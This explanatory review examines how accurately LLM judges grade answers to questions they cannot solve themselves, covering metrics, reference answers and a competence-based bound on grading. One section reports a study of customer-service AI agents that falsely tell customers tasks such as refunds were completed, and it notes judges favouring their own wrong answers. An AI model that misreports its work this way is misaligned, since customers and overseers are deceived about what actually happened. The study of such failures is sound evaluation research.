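# How accurately AI judges grade problems they cannot solve themselves

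## What it means to judge a problem one cannot solve

An AI judge is a large language model that grades text, most often text written by another language model. It either decides whether an answer to a question is correct or picks the better of two answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Judges have become much more common since then. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe judges that compare models' performance, provide feedback for training them, and label or generate data.

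A judge that agrees with human taste may still be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. It may grade a question that it would have got wrong itself, and the form of its verdict doesn't show this. Researchers need to know the true answer to measure how accurate such verdicts are, so most experiments use questions with one verifiable answer, such as sums, short facts and multiple-choice science questions. Applying their results to essays or advice requires an extra assumption. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) state in *Competence, Not Accuracy* that their study does not extend to such tasks.

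The model whose answer the judge grades is the candidate. (Papers also call the judge a verifier or evaluator, and the candidate a generator or agent.)

### Single and pairwise grading, with and without a reference

In single grading, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score or a label, such as "correct" or "incorrect". In pairwise grading, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Zheng and colleagues noted that pairwise grading is hard to scale, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, and that single scores can drift and miss small differences between answers.

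For a judge that does not know the answer, choosing between two responses and grading a single response also differ in difficulty. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) uses a pairwise test in which each pair has one correct and one incorrect response. The two responses often differ a lot in quality, which makes the choice easier than grading one response alone. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoids pairs because a forced choice between two answers resembles a multiple-choice question, which mixes answering the question with judging a response.

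Pairwise judges also tend to favour an answer for its place in the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. Researchers now commonly run each pair in both orders, but they treat contradictory verdicts differently. Krumdick and colleagues count a contradiction as a tie, while *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark of 350 response pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, counts it as an error. Under the *JudgeBench* rule, a judge that guesses at random each time would score about 25%, one that always picks the first answer would score zero, and one that consistently follows an irrelevant feature of the text would score about 50%. A score of 40% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the judge's two verdicts agreed.

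A reference answer is an answer given to the judge for comparison. Judging is reference-free when the prompt contains no such answer. Krumdick and colleagues tell a judge with a reference that the reference is always correct and that it should begin by comparing the response to it. They tell a judge without a reference that it will see only the response and should look for mistakes. As Chen and colleagues put it, supplying the correct answer turns judging into a comparison task.

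A human, another model or the judge itself may write the reference. In the last case, called a self-written reference, the judge first answers the question and then receives its own answer in the prompt. A reference can be wrong. MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues released, came with GPT-4 references for its mathematics and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found 15 of those 40 references wrong or inconsistent. One question is to find the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct area is 3. Because of a sign error, the GPT-4 reference gives the area as 0 and states that the three points lie on a line, so a judge that follows it will reject every correct answer.

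### What counts as failing to solve

Solving accuracy is the share of questions that the judge answers correctly when asked to solve them itself. Judging accuracy is the share of answers that it correctly marks as right or wrong. Researchers have to measure the two separately because a judge can succeed at one and fail at the other on the same question. Zheng and colleagues show an elementary math problem that GPT-4 solved when asked directly but misjudged after reading other models' wrong answers.

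"The judge cannot solve this question" sounds like a plain fact about a model. In practice it depends on how a study measures solving.

The way to measure whether a judge can solve a question that takes the least work is to have it try once. Krumdick and colleagues collected one response per model per question, had human analysts mark it wrong if any part was wrong, and sorted the questions by whether the judge's own response had passed. Lin and colleagues likewise sorted questions by whether the judge's own answer matched the key. A single attempt is a noisy measure because language models usually sample their words with some randomness, so a second attempt may end differently. A careless slip can put a solvable question in the "failed" group, and a blind guess on a four-option question puts it in the "solved" group one time in four.

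Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, reduced this noise by drawing 64 answers from each model to each question. They replaced the yes-or-no label with the pass rate, which is the share of those answers that are correct. For a model that succeeds about half the time, the pass rate has a standard error of about six percentage points. Zhou and colleagues also averaged pass rates over 15 models to measure how hard a question is in general. That average should not replace the judge's own pass rate, because a particular judge may fail on a question that most models usually answer correctly.

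Models that reason at length can reach their token limit, the maximum amount of text they may produce, before they answer a question. Chen and colleagues count such questions as unsolved, which substantially lowers measured accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet correctly answered 84.0% of the questions it finished and 62.6% of all the questions. For DeepSeek-V4-flash, a reasoning model, the figures were 94.8% and 73.0%.

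Chen and colleagues attribute the higher figures to survivorship bias, since a model is most likely to reach the length limit on questions it cannot solve. That seems right, but the model might have solved some of those questions with a longer limit. On a set of research mathematics questions, DeepSeek-V4-flash gave no answer 75% of the time, and Chen and colleagues treat its 8% solving accuracy there as a bound rather than a measurement.

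The triangle question shows how the label can flip. In a made-up example, a model attempts it 64 times. It gets the correct area of 3 in 30 attempts, gets a wrong number in 10 and hits the token limit in 24.

- A study that makes one attempt, and happens to draw one of the 30 correct ones, records the question as solved. It had a 53% chance of recording the opposite.
- A study that requires a pass rate of at least half, with unfinished attempts counted as failures, records it as unsolved: 30 out of 64 is 47%.
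- A study with the same cut-off that discards unfinished attempts records it as solved: 30 out of 40 is 75%.

The model is the same in all three. Two papers may report different results for how badly judges do on questions they "cannot solve" because the questions were sorted differently, so that is worth checking first.

### Scoring the judge

Every verdict in single grading is one of four types. The judge can accept a correct answer (a true positive, TP), reject a correct answer (a false negative, FN), reject a wrong answer (a true negative, TN) or accept a wrong answer (a false positive, FP). The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Most of the other measures combine these counts.

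Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. Cohen's kappa corrects the observed agreement between verdicts and truth, p_o, for p_e, the agreement expected if the verdicts were unrelated to the truth. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and the true positive rate.

When the judge gives scores, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. If the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, AUC equals balanced accuracy.

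The chance level of a measure is the score of a judge whose verdicts carry no information about correctness. Some measures have a fixed chance level and others do not. The extreme case of a judge that accepts every answer shows why this matters. If 80 of 100 answers are correct, this judge has 80 true positives, 20 false positives, and no true or false negatives. The last column of the table shows the same judge grading a weaker candidate, with only 20 of 100 answers correct.

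| Measure | Formula | Chance level | 80 of 100 correct | 20 of 100 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all verdicts | not fixed | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | not fixed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True negative rate | TN / (TN + FP) | not fixed | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + TNR) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
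| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | not fixed | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| AUC | P(correct scores higher) + ½ P(tie) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If a judge accepts every answer from a candidate that is right 80% of the time, its accuracy is 80% and its F1 is 0.89, which would look respectable in a results table. Its kappa is zero because it agrees with the truth exactly as often as chance predicts (1.00 × 0.80 + 0.00 × 0.20 = 0.80). Its AUC is one half because every answer gets the same score, which makes every comparison a tie. Accuracy and F1 fall sharply when the candidate gets worse, even though the judge has not changed, so readers can't interpret either one without knowing how often the candidate is right.

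Raw accuracy can also mislead when the judges being compared are useful. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on a test set in which 8.3% of the responses broke a policy. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable responses; Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. Judge B has the higher raw accuracy (0.90 to 0.85) because most of the responses were acceptable, but Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75).

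Collot and colleagues also prefer balanced accuracy because people use judges to compare candidates. The gap a judge reports between two candidates' shares of correct answers equals the true gap multiplied by (TPR + TNR − 1), where TPR and TNR are the judge's true positive and true negative rates. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.6 shrinks a ten-point gap to five points. At a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the reported gap is zero. The derivation assumes that both rates are the same for every candidate.

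A judge that guesses at random has an expected kappa of zero whatever the share of correct answers, but the kappa of a judge that does better than chance depends on that share. A judge that grades 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong answers accurately has a kappa of 0.80 when half the answers are correct, and 0.59 when nine in ten are.

Pairwise tests avoid an uneven mix of correct and wrong responses when each pair contains one of each. For single grading, Zhou and colleagues drew eight answers per question from each candidate, four correct and four wrong where the 64 samples allowed it, and reported balanced accuracy. When the judge ran out of space before giving a verdict, they counted the result as half an acceptance and half a rejection.

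These precautions matter most when comparing questions the judge can solve with questions it cannot. Questions the judge cannot solve are often hard for the candidate too, so that group tends to contain more wrong answers. Lin and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, reached an F1 of 96.85 (out of 100) when judging answers to school mathematics questions it had solved, and 0.00 on the ones it had missed. The size of that gap is weak evidence of the judge's skill, because in a group with no correct answers, F1 is zero if the judge accepts even one wrong answer, however many others it rejects. After further splitting the questions by whether the candidate had been right, Lin and colleagues concluded that the mix of correct and wrong answers influenced the results more than the judge's ability to solve the questions did.

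Krumdick and colleagues compare the problem to marking an exam, asking whether a student who failed a question can grade other people's answers to it without the answer key. They found that an AI judge agreed less with human graders on questions it had answered wrongly.

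## Judging accuracy on questions the judge gets wrong, with and without an answer key

Krumdick and colleagues measured how far five judges' agreement with human graders drops on questions the judges have missed, with and without a reference.

### The questions and the human labels

Krumdick and colleagues' BFF-Bench contains 160 business and finance questions, arranged as 80 two-part conversations. A team of finance professionals wrote the questions and a worked answer to each. Each question took about an hour to write and check.

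In one question, Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 after two. The task is to show the effect on her accounts for 2023. An accounting standard, IFRS 16, lets her treat a lease of low-value items as a running cost spread evenly over the two years. The total of $21,000 comes to $10,500 a year, so the nine months from April to December cost $7,875. She has paid only $3,000 of that, so the accounts must show the other $4,875 as owed. A judge with no worked answer could easily accept a tidy response that charged only the $3,000.

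Krumdick and colleagues added the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, after correcting the faulty GPT-4 reference answers by hand. Six models each answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three annotators compared each response with the human-written reference answer and marked it "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure".

The annotators often disagreed, and all three gave the same label, other than "not sure", to 54% of the responses. In one conversation about pension plans from the released labels, one annotator marked GPT-4o's second reply correct and the other two chose "not sure". Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of responses that had no majority or a majority of "not sure", so their results cover only answers that most of the annotators could judge correct or incorrect.

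Five of the six models then served as judges: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and 01.AI's Yi 1.5 34B. The sixth, Google's Gemma 2 2B, was left out because it too often failed to give a verdict in the required format. Each judge gave five verdicts, writing out its reasoning before each one, and the majority verdict counted. GPT-4o was the best solver, answering 68.1% of the finance questions and 75.0% of the MT-Bench questions correctly, so its "missed" group has only about 60 questions.

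### How far agreement falls

The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the human labels when the prompt contained no reference. The figures come from the paper's April 2026 revision and differ from those in the first version, from March 2025.

| Judge | Pairwise, solved | Pairwise, missed | Single, solved | Single, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 ± 0.02 | 0.30 ± 0.09 | 0.46 ± 0.07 | 0.16 ± 0.14 |
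| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 ± 0.03 | 0.39 ± 0.06 | 0.61 ± 0.08 | 0.13 ± 0.06 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 ± 0.07 | −0.08 ± 0.09 | 0.48 ± 0.09 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 ± 0.05 | 0.21 ± 0.07 | 0.31 ± 0.11 | 0.08 ± 0.07 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 ± 0.12 | 0.13 ± 0.09 | 0.23 ± 0.11 | 0.18 ± 0.09 |

If GPT-4o had never contradicted itself when the order of a pair changed, its pairwise kappa scores would mean that it picked the right response 89% of the time on questions it had solved and 65% of the time on questions it had missed, compared with 50% for random guessing.

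In pairwise grading, every judge lost more than half of its agreement above chance. Most judges still did better than guessing on questions they had missed. Eight of the ten intervals for these questions lie above zero, although the lower bounds for GPT-4o and Qwen in single grading are only 0.02 and 0.01. The two intervals that include zero both belong to Phi-4, whose verdicts on these questions were no better than chance.

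Yi is the exception in single grading. Its intervals for solved and missed questions overlap almost completely, so the data show no clear drop in accuracy on the questions it missed. Yi was also the weakest judge on the questions it had solved, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

The intervals are wide because there are few questions. Krumdick and colleagues calculated them by resampling whole questions, since a judge's verdicts on several responses to the same question are not independent. The table therefore supports the conclusion that four of the five judges show a large drop, but the judges cannot be ranked reliably on the questions they missed.

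The drop probably looks larger because each judge's own responses were among those it graded. These were always correct on questions the judge had solved and always wrong on questions it had missed, so a judge that favoured its own work would gain agreement in the first group and lose it in the second. Krumdick and colleagues found that, in single grading, judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, and that this gap was especially large when they had no reference.

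The effect could also be sizeable in pairwise grading. When three of the six models answer a question correctly, there are nine pairs of a right and a wrong response, and three of them include the judge's own response. Accepting its own mistake is still bad judging, but it is weaker evidence of how the judge would grade another model's work.

### Whether missed questions are simply harder to grade

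The drop might be unrelated to whether the judge can solve the questions. Hard questions may lead to long, muddled responses that any grader would find difficult, or their human labels may be less reliable. Either problem would lower agreement on these questions even for a judge that knew every answer.

Krumdick and colleagues put the human-written reference in the prompt and had the same judges grade the same responses. On the questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, its kappa rose from 0.30 to 0.83 in pairwise grading and from 0.16 to 0.81 in single grading. Phi-4's pairwise kappa rose from −0.08 to 0.75. Every judge's kappa rose by at least 0.42 in both formats.

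This answers most of the objection. If the responses had been unreadable or the labels close to random, a reference could not have raised agreement that far. Some extra difficulty does remain, and it shows best in pairwise grading, where the mix of right and wrong responses is the same in both groups:

| Judge | Solved minus missed, no reference | Solved minus missed, human reference |
|---|---|---|
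| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Phi-4 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.18 | 0.21 |

For the first four judges, the reference removed between two thirds and nearly all of the gap. For Yi, it raised agreement in both groups but barely changed the gap.

In single grading, GPT-4o with a human reference agreed with people more on the questions it had missed (kappa of 0.81) than on those it had solved (0.59). The difference may only reflect a different share of correct responses in the two groups, which affects kappa.

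The human annotators worked from the same references as the judges, with instructions to treat each reference as correct even when they spotted an error in it. A judge that followed a flawed reference would therefore tend to agree with the annotators. This probably inflates the figures only slightly, because the professionals checked every reference.

A harder problem is that the test cannot show whether a judge grades badly because it missed the question or because the question is hard. A reference helps wherever the correct answer is difficult to find, and even a judge that solved a hard question might have graded answers to it badly without a reference. Separating the two explanations requires comparing judges that solved a question with judges that missed it.

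### Correct, wrong and irrelevant references

Another experiment by Krumdick and colleagues comes close to that comparison. They kept only the questions where people had already marked GPT-4o's response as correct, so that they could use those responses as references. They then measured how well all five judges graded with different references in the prompt.

| Reference in the prompt | Kappa, judge solved the question | Kappa, judge missed the question |
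|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.74 ± 0.06 | 0.57 ± 0.08 |
| GPT-4o's own, marked correct by people | 0.66 ± 0.07 | 0.52 ± 0.09 |
| None | 0.56 ± 0.08 | 0.22 ± 0.09 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.47 ± 0.08 | 0.09 ± 0.10 |
| Human-written, then altered to be wrong | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.09 |

For every question here, at least one of the models could find the answer, and the gap without a reference is still large (0.56 against 0.22). So questions that no model can solve cannot explain the whole gap. Part of it must reflect which judges are in each group, because GPT-4o appears only in the "solved" column and the "missed" column contains only weaker judges.

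The references from GPT-4o did almost as well as the human-written ones, and the intervals overlap. Correctness matters most, whoever wrote the reference. The judge's own unchecked answers gave no such benefit on the questions it had missed. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that people who use judges can save effort by checking model-written references instead of writing their own.

Giving the judge a reference answer from a different question did not help, so the gain from an answer key does not come merely from having more text to compare. The mismatched answer also did little clear harm.

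The altered references were much more damaging. Human editors kept the original's style but changed its reasoning or facts so that it reached a different final answer. An altered reference for Abigail's lease might put the expense at $3,000, and a judge that followed it would reject the correct $7,875. On questions the judges had solved, these references cut kappa from 0.56 to 0.22, removing most of the advantage of having solved them. On questions the judges had missed, they made no measurable difference (0.22 without a reference and 0.24 with a wrong one).

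Krumdick and colleagues report that a small judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, could grade the same responses better with correct, human-written references than the larger GPT-4o could without them. They also tested simple automatic methods, such as counting the words a response shares with the reference. The worst judge with a reference beat the best of these methods, but some judges without one did no better than counting shared words.

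A judge that followed every altered reference would have rejected almost every response and scored a kappa near zero. The judges scored higher because they sometimes accepted correct responses. Most of these acceptances were mistakes, such as stating that the response agreed with the reference when it did not. In a few cases, GPT-4o identified the reference as wrong and did not follow it. For example, when an altered reference swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts, GPT-4o pointed out the error and accepted a response from Phi-4 that defined both correctly.

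### When a judge overrules its reference

It is useful for a judge to overrule a wrong reference answer, but it might also overrule a correct one. If so, supplying the right answer would not always make its grading accurate. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably 13 judges follow a reference that contradicts what they learned in training.

Lee and colleagues took short factual questions from four public datasets and replaced each correct reference answer with a wrong one. In a "random swap", the replacement came from another question and only had to be of the same type, such as a person's name. For a question about a goalkeeper, the correct reference "Gianluigi Buffon" might become "Joyce John II". In a "plausible swap", OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. They kept only swaps that conflicted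 with the judges' own knowledge.

Each judge then graded one sentence that matched the original answer and one that matched the replacement. The judges were told to grade against the reference, so after a swap they should have accepted the sentence about Joyce John II and rejected the one about Buffon. A judge that relied on its own knowledge instead would get both wrong and score 0%, while one that rejected everything would score 50%.

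On SciQ, a set of science questions, the results with random swaps were:

| Judge | Accuracy with original references | Accuracy with swapped references |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The most common failure was to reject a sentence that clearly matched the reference. Plausible swaps had a smaller effect, but GPT-4o's accuracy still fell from 99.1% to 77.1% on the same dataset. Larger judges were not less affected, and Qwen 2.5 32B was more affected than the 7B version. The reasoning models did far better, and GPT-5 lost less than three percentage points on every dataset.

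Changing the prompt helped GPT-4o only a little. A stricter instruction reduced its loss with random swaps on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased that loss to 66.2 points, but reduced the loss with plausible swaps. Lee and colleagues explain that written reasoning gives the model more opportunity to use its prior knowledge when the reference is absurd.

These results seem to undermine the human-reference experiment because the two studies scored the judges differently. Lee and colleagues counted a verdict as right if it followed the reference, even when the reference was false, whereas Krumdick and colleagues counted it as right if it matched the human label. When GPT-4o overruled the altered reference about annuities, Krumdick and colleagues counted its verdict as right, but Lee and colleagues' rule would have counted it as wrong.

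Lee and colleagues also looked at questions where the judge's own answer had differed from the original reference. They used the judge's answer as the swapped reference, and the judge graded about as accurately with it as with the original. They take this as evidence that the errors come from conflict between the reference and the judge's knowledge. But on these questions the original reference conflicted with the judge's answer, and it did not lower accuracy compared with the swapped reference.

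A better explanation is that judges tend to be less certain about questions they get wrong, so they defer to the reference. Two other results from Lee and colleagues fit this explanation. Judges resisted a swapped reference more when it named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, and more on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly. If this explanation is right, overruling the reference is mostly a problem on questions the judge can already answer. The dangerous exception is when the judge is confident in a wrong answer, because it may then reject a correct reference too.

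### A specification that barely helps

The references so far were short answers or worked solutions to a single question. Checking the work of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, involves comparing a long log with a list of requirements. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied customer-service agents that told the customer a task was done when it was not. For example, an agent might announce a refund that is not recorded in the company's database. A program determined the true outcome by checking whether the database ended in the required state.

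Five judges read logs that included about 95 of these false successes and about 105 real ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the highest AUC, 0.640, with the agent's closing message removed. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, reached at most 0.573 and 0.554.

Advani then gave three of the judges the full task specification, which listed the customer's situation, the expected actions and the success criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.632. Advani compares this with the earlier best of 0.640 and concludes that the judges had the information but failed to use it.

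That comparison puts the specification at a slight disadvantage, because the 0.640 came from a prompt without the closing message and the 0.632 from one that included it. With the closing message in both prompts, the specification raised Claude's AUC from 0.576 to 0.632 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.529, and left Llama 3.3 70B's almost unchanged (0.530 and 0.528). With so few logs, an AUC near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.04, so even these gains may be noise. None of the three judges improved nearly as much as judges did when given a worked answer on the finance questions.

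The logs did contain useful evidence. A simple classifier trained on word and short-phrase counts from labelled logs reached an AUC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. The judges, however, had no labelled examples to learn from.

Advani attributes the errors to the judges' reliance on confident wording. Three of the judges gave logs with phrases such as "successfully" completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher than logs in which the agent admitted failure. This reliance explains some of the errors, but part of the gap in scores is reasonable. An agent that says it could not complete a task has usually not completed it, so a careful judge should be more certain about that case.

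The same problem makes a second experiment hard to use. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping, the best judge scored an AUC of 0.54. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, but the logs contained only failures, some admitted by the agent and some not, so the right answer was always "no." A perfect judge that was equally sure of each "no" would score 0.5, so a low AUC on this test does not show bad judging.

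The customer-service result is therefore the useful part. It is weaker evidence about answer keys than the finance experiment because the specification lists only what should happen, and the judge still has to work out from a long log what actually happened. Advani also did not measure whether the judges could have completed the tasks themselves. Still, the result suggests that giving a judge the requirements is not enough when comparing them with the work is difficult.

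### Reasoning models as judges

All five judges in the finance experiment date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. Newer models solve many more questions, but we can't infer from that how well they grade the ones they still miss. The drops measured for GPT-4o and Phi-4 may not apply to newer models.

In a related study, *REFGRADER*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's reasoning model, grade proofs for olympiad problems from 0 to 7. Gemini itself had written 90 of the proofs, for problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A second set contained proofs that many models had written for problems from two 2025 competitions.

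Without reference solutions, Gemini's scores correlated with the human scores (0.60 and 0.67), but it scored weak proofs too high. On the 2025 competitions, its average error was 2.3 points, compared with about 1.9 if every proof had been given the average human score. On the shortlisted problems, the two errors were almost equal, at about 1.8 and 1.7 points.

Gemini struggled mostly with partial credit. It was much better at separating nearly complete proofs from poor ones, and Mahdavi and colleagues expect that it would have done well if it had only needed to mark proofs "correct" or "not correct". They also point out that a judge that can solve a problem may still be unable to award partial credit fairly, because a student's unfinished proof may use a method the judge cannot complete.

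Mahdavi and colleagues gave the model reference solutions collected from an online mathematics forum. The model finds the solution most similar to the proof, breaks that solution into steps, divides the seven points among the steps and then grades the proof. This brought its scores closer to those of human graders. Because the procedure adds a marking scheme as well as a reference, its advantage over the single prompt doesn't show how much the reference alone contributes.

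Mahdavi and colleagues did not sort these single-prompt results by whether Gemini could solve each problem, so we can't tell from them whether a reasoning model has the same drop in accuracy as GPT-4o. Krumdick and colleagues say they used a small set of models because each new one requires another round of human grading. Adding a new judge would now take less work than the original study, because the labels for the 1,200 responses are public and experts would only need to grade the new judge's own answers to the 200 questions.

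## The argument that grading requires solving

Chen and colleagues propose an explanation for why judges grade worse on questions they have answered incorrectly. They argue that a judge without a reference answer can only compare an answer with the one it would have given, so grading a question requires solving it. If that is right, a judge's ability to solve limits its ability to grade, and they derive a formula for the limit.

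*SkillOpt* (2026) describes a program that improves an AI agent by rewriting a document of instructions, called a skill. The program keeps a new version only if the agent then scores better on a set of held-out questions, and scoring its answers requires an answer key. Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether a judge could replace the key, and whether a developer could check this before relying on the judge.

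### The premises

Suppose a question has k options and one of them is correct. The candidate picks an option, and the judge sees the question and the pick. The argument then has four premises:

1. The judge works out its own answer, and the candidate's answer does not influence it.
2. The judge's own answer is correct with probability c.
3. When the judge's own answer is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the k − 1 wrong options.
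4. The judge accepts the candidate's answer if it matches its own and rejects it otherwise.

Chen and colleagues call c the judge's competence. It is close to solving accuracy, but it applies to the answer the judge reaches while grading, which may differ from the one it reaches when solving the problem alone.

Judges that write out their reasoning sometimes solve the problem before giving a verdict. Zhou and colleagues examined correct answers that judges had rejected and found that, on hard problems, 39.1% of the rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. This supports the first premise, although most of the rejections contained no such mistake. Lee and colleagues found that the judges they tested often relied on their own knowledge even when told to follow a reference, which also suggests that judges consult their own answers.

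The first premise also assumes that a judge reaches its own answer independently of the answers it grades, which is more doubtful. Zheng and colleagues saw GPT-4 solve an elementary problem but misjudge answers to it, and the wrong answers it read seem to have changed its own.

### Deriving the limit

If the candidate's answer is correct, the judge accepts it only when its own answer is also correct. The true positive rate is therefore c.

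The judge accepts a candidate's wrong answer only if it is wrong itself, which has probability 1 − c, and has chosen the same one of the k − 1 wrong options. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, is therefore (1 − c)/(k − 1).

For yes-or-no verdicts, AUC is half of (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate). Substituting the two rates gives

AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1)).

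The judge grades better than chance (an AUC above 0.5) only when ck is greater than 1, so its solving accuracy c must exceed 1/k. That is the success rate of a blind guess, which is 25% with four options and 20% with five.

Free-text answers have no fixed list of options, so two independent mistakes almost never coincide. Chen and colleagues treat this as the limit in which k goes to infinity. The false positive rate falls to zero and the AUC becomes (1 + c)/2. A judge with the same competence therefore has a higher AUC on free text than on multiple choice, because it no longer endorses a wrong answer by making the same mistake.

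The table applies the formula to two cases that Chen and colleagues measured, both with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as the judge. The last two rows set c to 0 for a question that the judge always fails, a case that Chen and colleagues do not work out.

| Case | k | c | True positive rate | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | 4 | 0.626 | 0.626 | 0.125 | 0.751 |
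| Sonnet, research mathematics | 5 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.183 | 0.542 |
| A question the judge always fails | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A question the judge always fails | free text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

On a four-option question that it always gets wrong, the judge rejects every correct answer and accepts a third of the wrong ones, which is worse than guessing. On free-text questions it rejects every answer. That gives it an AUC of 0.5, the same as flipping a coin, but a coin flip would accept half of the correct answers.

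When a judge has missed a question once, c may still be well above zero. The triangle question in the made-up example had a c of 0.47, so it had a 53% chance of counting as missed. This helps explain why most judges in the finance experiment did somewhat better than chance on the questions they had missed.

The formula matches one broad pattern in the evidence. Zhou and colleagues found that judges accept fewer correct answers as problems get harder, while their rejection of wrong answers shows no clear trend. When there are many possible answers, the formula predicts that the true positive rate falls as c falls and the false positive rate stays close to zero.

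The argument is less accurate about how strict judges are. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B graded short free-text answers to factual questions. At its default setting, it accepted 70–80% of them, including many wrong ones. A judge that accepted only answers matching its own would almost never accept a wrong free-text answer.

### Shared mistakes and noisy scores

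The third premise is that the judge's mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options, but a multiple-choice question often has one especially tempting wrong option. If the judge and the candidate were trained on similar data, both may choose it. Chen and colleagues therefore write the formula more generally as AUC = (1 + c − ρ)/2, where ρ is the probability that the judge's answer matches the candidate's wrong one.

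If Sonnet's mistakes on GPQA-Diamond were evenly spread, ρ would be 0.125 and the AUC would be 0.751. If Sonnet made the candidate's mistake every time it was wrong, ρ would be 0.374 and the AUC would fall to 0.626. In that worst case the AUC always equals c, so a judge would need to solve more than half of the questions to grade better than chance. Solving more than 1/k of the questions is therefore necessary for grading better than chance, but not sufficient.

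Random variation in the judge's scores also pulls the AUC towards 0.5. If noise reverses the order of one in ten pairs of right and wrong answers that the judge would otherwise score differently, the AUC loses a fifth of its advantage over chance and falls from 0.751 to about 0.70.

Since shared mistakes and noise both lower the AUC, Chen and colleagues treat the formula as an upper bound. The bound holds only if judges share the candidate's mistakes at least as often as an even spread implies. A judge that tended to make different mistakes could exceed it even if all the other premises held.

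### How difficulty can look like grading skill

A judge that cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one can still have an AUC well above 0.5 if it gives higher scores to answers to easier questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an easy question and a hard question that each have ten answers. Nine answers to the easy question are correct and all ten get a score of 1, while one answer to the hard question is correct and all ten get a score of 0. The AUC is 0.9 across all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question, because every answer to the same question has the same score.

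Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two sources of a pooled AUC:

pooled AUC = λ × (AUC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUC between questions),

where λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. In the example, 18 of the 100 pairs do, so the score has no information about them and gets half credit. It orders 81 of the other 82 pairs correctly. The total is 9 + 81 = 90 out of 100.

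If a test has only one answer per question, λ is zero and the pooled AUC contains no comparisons within a question. Bulut found that difficulty alone could then produce a very high AUC. He scored each of 256 attempts by Llama 3.3 70B at each of 64 GPQA-Diamond questions by how often the other attempts at the same question succeeded. This score uses nothing from the attempt itself, yet it reached an AUC of 0.917. A judge would have to estimate difficulty from the question, so it would probably score lower, but it could still do well enough to appear skilled.

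Chen and colleagues remove the problem by comparing right answers only with wrong answers to the same question. If the judge lowers its score for every answer to a hard question, the reduction cancels out. The method needs several answers per question, with at least one right and one wrong. It therefore excludes questions that the candidate always solves or always fails, and the result applies only to questions the candidate sometimes solves.

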